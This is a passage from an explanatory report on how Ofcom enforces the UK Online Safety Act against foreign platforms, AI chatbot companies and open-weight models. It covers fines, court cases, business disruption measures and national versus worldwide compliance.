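Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft law, blamed Ofcom's reading of it. He believes the law requires platforms to look for illegal content before anyone complains, and that Ofcom was wrong to tell the committee otherwise. But that dispute concerns illegal content, so it can't fully explain why children's exposure to lawful but harmful material hardly changed.

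Woods's explanation fits the evidence best, because companies have changed most where the regulator made specific, checkable demands. MLex reports that services carried out more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. There are signs that the checks work on pornography sites. YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children* reports that 8% of online children tried to visit them, and nearly nine in ten of those visits lasted under 30 seconds. In STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, credits public and private pressure with "significant safety improvements", particularly against grooming. But Ofcom was still asking Meta, TikTok and YouTube how they kept harmful content away from children, a much vaguer demand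 than an age check.

The survey results may understate how much similar duties would change chatbots, because a chatbot's provider has more direct control over what users see. On X, the share of Grok's images showing minimal attire fell by about four fifths in two weeks, without a fine, once the company decided to act.

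## Enforcing rules on foreign developers and open-weight models

X limited Grok before any media regulator had fined the company, but X has staff and customers in Britain. A foreign company with no office or bank account there can ignore Ofcom with much less risk, and several websites have done so. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control because when someone runs a private copy, there is no provider for Ofcom to contact.

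### What a foreign company has to lose

A British broadcaster keeps its studios, staff and bank accounts in Britain and sells its advertising there, so if it loses its licence, it probably loses the whole business. A foreign AI company in a dispute with Ofcom can lose, at most, its British customers.

Suppose a British news channel and an American chatbot company each have £60 million in annual UK revenue and make £12 million in profit on it. The channel has no other income, while the chatbot company's worldwide revenue is £2 billion. If a new rule costs each of them £15 million a year to follow, the channel has to cut other costs or close, but the chatbot company can leave the UK and lose 3% of its revenue. The risk of a fine gives the company another reason to leave. The UK penalty cap is based on worldwide revenue, so the company could be fined up to £200 million, more than 16 years of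 its UK profit.

A fine deters a company only if the regulator can collect it. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that Ofcom can get a court judgment against a company with British assets and send in bailiffs (Griffiths, 2026). If the assets are abroad, Ofcom has to find them and identify people it can sue, and a foreign court may refuse to recognise the British judgment. Ofcom (2026) includes broadcasters, telecoms companies and most of the biggest technology companies among the companies from which fines are easier to collect.

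Most of the leading AI developers also have a UK presence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Ofcom can also gather information by inspecting a company's premises and interviewing its staff, according to Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*.

Large companies have tended to fight Ofcom in British courts instead of ignoring it. Meta, X and TikTok lost their case over Ofcom's information requests on all five grounds, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). Meta has also challenged how Ofcom calculates fines from worldwide revenue, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, said that the three companies had 50 lawyers in court that week, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's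 *Oral evidence* (2026). Spending that much on lawyers suggests that the companies don't think they could leave Ofcom's fines unpaid.

### From a local representative to a block

The mildest tool is a duty to appoint a local representative, which gives the authorities somebody to contact and perhaps to sue. Türkiye has required this of large social networks since 2020, with escalating penalties. Twitter did not comply after two fines, but complied about two months after BTK, the telecoms authority, banned Turkish companies from advertising on it. The next penalty would have been a court order to slow the site down.

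| Tool, from mildest to strongest | Who decides in the UK | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Local representative | The Online Safety Act does not require one | Türkiye and the EU require one from many foreign services |
| Fine | Ofcom, though it needs a court to recover an unpaid fine | RTÜK's fines apply even while a broadcaster contests them |
| Cutting off payments and advertising | A court | BTK can ban advertising without one |
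| Removal from app stores | A court, unless the store agrees to act | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google in 2025, leaving the decision to them |
| Blocking by internet providers | A court | Arcom can order blocks on pornographic sites itself, and officials in Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok |

Ofcom calls the last three tools "business disruption measures". They don't require the foreign company's cooperation, because the orders go to banks, advertising firms, app stores and internet providers that do business in Britain. An order against payment firms would badly hurt a subscription chatbot but have little effect on a free one. Removing an app from app stores leaves the website working, and people can get round a block with a VPN.

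Katten warns that individuals abroad could also face criminal prosecution for certain breaches, such as defying Ofcom's information requests, and might risk arrest if they travelled to the UK. But the Act rules out prosecution once Ofcom has imposed a fine or obtained a disruption order, according to SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act*.

### 4chan and the sites that blocked Britain

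4chan, an anonymous American message board, is the best-known company to refuse outright to comply. In April 2025 Ofcom asked for its assessment of the risks from illegal content, got no answer, and fined it £20,000 that October. In March 2026 Ofcom added £450,000 for missing age checks and £70,000 for two other breaches, according to its *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). Further penalties of £800 a day could run only until 1 June, adding at most about £48,000.

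4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional right to free speech. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom is part of a foreign state and is immune from such lawsuits. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". The judge did not decide whether the demands violated the constitution or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

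Ofcom won the case, but the judgment gives it little hope of collecting the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as noting that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and treats the matter as settled, which it is not. But Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of parliament on 20 October that Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover some fines if foreign courts stood in the way. 4chan still refuses to comply, and Byrne says the site is prepared for Ofcom to seek a block.

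Few of the other companies have paid either. By 6 October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of Dawes's evidence that, of the other nine, four had blocked British users and three were carrying on unchanged. The remaining two may have complied without paying. Ofcom's enforcement director told LBC in April that one company had done so.

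Ofcom is more effective than the number of fines paid suggests. Youngtek, which runs four pornographic sites, has introduced age checks since the breaches for which it was fined £600,000 (Ofcom (2026)), and another pornography provider did so in a case that ended with a £730,000 fine (Ofcom (2026)). Byrne says that Ofcom has sent demands to roughly 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. Ofcom also began with small overseas sites, so its record is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would respond. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay.

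A small company can end a case without paying a fine by blocking British users. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the American provider of a suicide forum £950,000 after finding illegal material on the forum, which is reportedly linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. The provider then closed a gap in its geoblock, and most people in Britain can no longer open the forum without a VPN. Ofcom announced in July that it had no legal route left, because a court can order disruption measures only while a breach continues, and an unpaid fine alone isn't enough to justify them.

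Ofcom wants Parliament to consider changing this. Griffiths suggests allowing orders for non-payment, and pre-emptive orders against sites that could easily lift their geoblock. He also suggests a lower threshold for urgent interim orders, and wider orders that cover copies of a blocked site. The same changes would help against a companion app that blocked UK users during an investigation and quietly restored access six months later. They would also let Ofcom act against services that are obeying the law, so the courts would need to examine such requests carefully.

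Some services withdrew from the UK without being fined. Civitai, a website where people share AI image models, blocked British users in July 2025, saying it could not afford to comply with the Online Safety Act. The image host Imgur also blocked British users that September, but it was under investigation by the data protection regulator at the time, so Ofcom was not the only likely cause.

### The American response

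American politicians have taken up the forums' complaint. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity so that Americans could sue them over orders restricting speech. Either bill would reverse the rule under which 4chan lost. Both were still before Congress in October and will lapse unless it passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

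Wyoming legislators proposed a state version of GRANITE before the bills reached Congress. Federal law controls foreign governments' immunity, so a state can't do much about it, but a state can bar its courts from enforcing foreign judgments. New York did this for some libel judgments in 2008, and Congress passed a national law two years later. That law covers only defamation, so it wouldn't protect 4chan from Ofcom's fines.

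The US government has acted without waiting for new laws. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country over what it called censorship of Americans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. A few months earlier, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission had warned large technology companies that restricting Americans' speech to satisfy foreign governments might break US consumer protection law.

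These measures make it harder to punish a company that has no assets in Britain. They cannot stop a British court from ordering a British internet provider to block a website, or bailiffs from seizing property in London. American officials could still threaten tariffs to make the British government change the rules, and that change would help large companies as well as small ones.

### When anyone can download the model

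An ordinary chatbot provider runs the model on its own computers, so it can quickly add a filter that affects every user. The developer of an open-weight model loses control of a copy once somebody downloads it. The developer can't see what the copy produces, correct the copy or take it back. Users can remove the filters that surround the model, and can often undo much of its safety training by training it further.

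Fining the developer for each bad output would therefore make little sense. A regulator could instead ask what the developer did before release, for example whether it removed abuse images from the training data. Beyond that, regulators have to put pressure on users and on the companies that host models or build apps with them.

How well a regulator can enforce rules on open-weight models depends on the size of the model. The most capable ones need expensive servers, so most people use them through a company, which the regulator can pursue. Many image generators, however, run on a home computer with a good graphics card. The regulator would therefore have the least control over fake nudes and abuse images made in private, which are among the harms governments most want to prevent.

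Hosts are easier to find than users, and payment companies can influence them without a court order. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. Users then put thousands of these models on another hosting site. Removing the models made them harder to find but did not destroy the copies.

### Running somebody else's model in the UK

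The Online Safety Act places its duties on whoever controls who can use a service, and the government's plan takes the same approach. According to DCMS, providers would have to assess the risk that "their service" produces illegal content, regardless of who trained the model. A London start-up that put a downloaded Chinese model into a companion app would be responsible for the app's answers. It could not pass that responsibility to the developer but, unlike a company that rents a model, it could retrain its own copy.

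The consultation leaves open whether a cloud company that runs open-weight models for other businesses would have duties for what their apps produce. Such a company may never deal with the public, but it could add a filter that protects the users of many apps. A developer that only publishes a model's weights would probably have no duties for what other people's apps produce.

Websites that host models may already have duties under the Act. Smith includes platforms for developing and sharing software among the services it covers, and a site where users upload models works in much the same way. But the Act requires such sites to deal with illegal content, and a general image model is legal even if somebody could use it to make an illegal picture.

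Criminal law can deal with tools built for abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025, made it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government has also announced a ban on nudification apps, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). If somebody makes an illegal intimate image with an ordinary model at home, only the police can act, because there is no service for Ofcom to supervise.

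### One global version or many national ones

One prediction is that the strictest large market will set the rule for everyone. When that market is the EU, the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". A company adapts its product to European law and sells that version everywhere because running two versions costs more. The competing prediction is that AI providers will make national versions, since software is much easier to vary by country than cars or chemicals.

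A provider will apply a British filter worldwide if that costs less than running a separate one for Britain. If a separate filter costs £2 million a year and worldwide use would lose £10 million of business elsewhere, the provider will keep the filter in Britain. If worldwide use would lose only £1 million, a single version is cheaper.

If developers apply a British rule worldwide, their models' answers should change in Canada and Brazil at about the same time as in Britain, including answers that are lawful there. If developers apply the rule only in Britain, answers should differ by country, and a British user who connects through a VPN server abroad should get the foreign version.

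Companies have so far mostly responded to a country's rules by changing or withdrawing their services only in that country. X geoblocked certain images only where they were illegal, HBO Max withdrew *Jasmine* only from Türkiye, and four of the providers Ofcom fined blocked users in Britain but kept operating elsewhere. The block on Deutsche Welle's site likewise applied only in Türkiye. Ofcom asks only for national changes, since the Act covers a service's operation in the UK or its effect on British users. The American warnings about foreign censorship give companies another reason not to apply foreign restrictions to users in the United States.

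Some evidence supports the other prediction. X's limits on what the Grok account would do with pictures of real people applied worldwide, but authorities in many countries were objecting at once, so no single strict country set the rule. Nearly every government wants AI tools to refuse to make abuse images, so Britain might help bring that about worldwide, but it would be much less likely to change how a chatbot discusses immigration with Americans.

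Developers of open-weight models can try to divide the market by country through the licence, even though the downloaded file is the same everywhere. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has released models under a licence that excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. A hobbyist in Leeds can ignore that clause, but a British company that builds a product on the model takes a legal risk.
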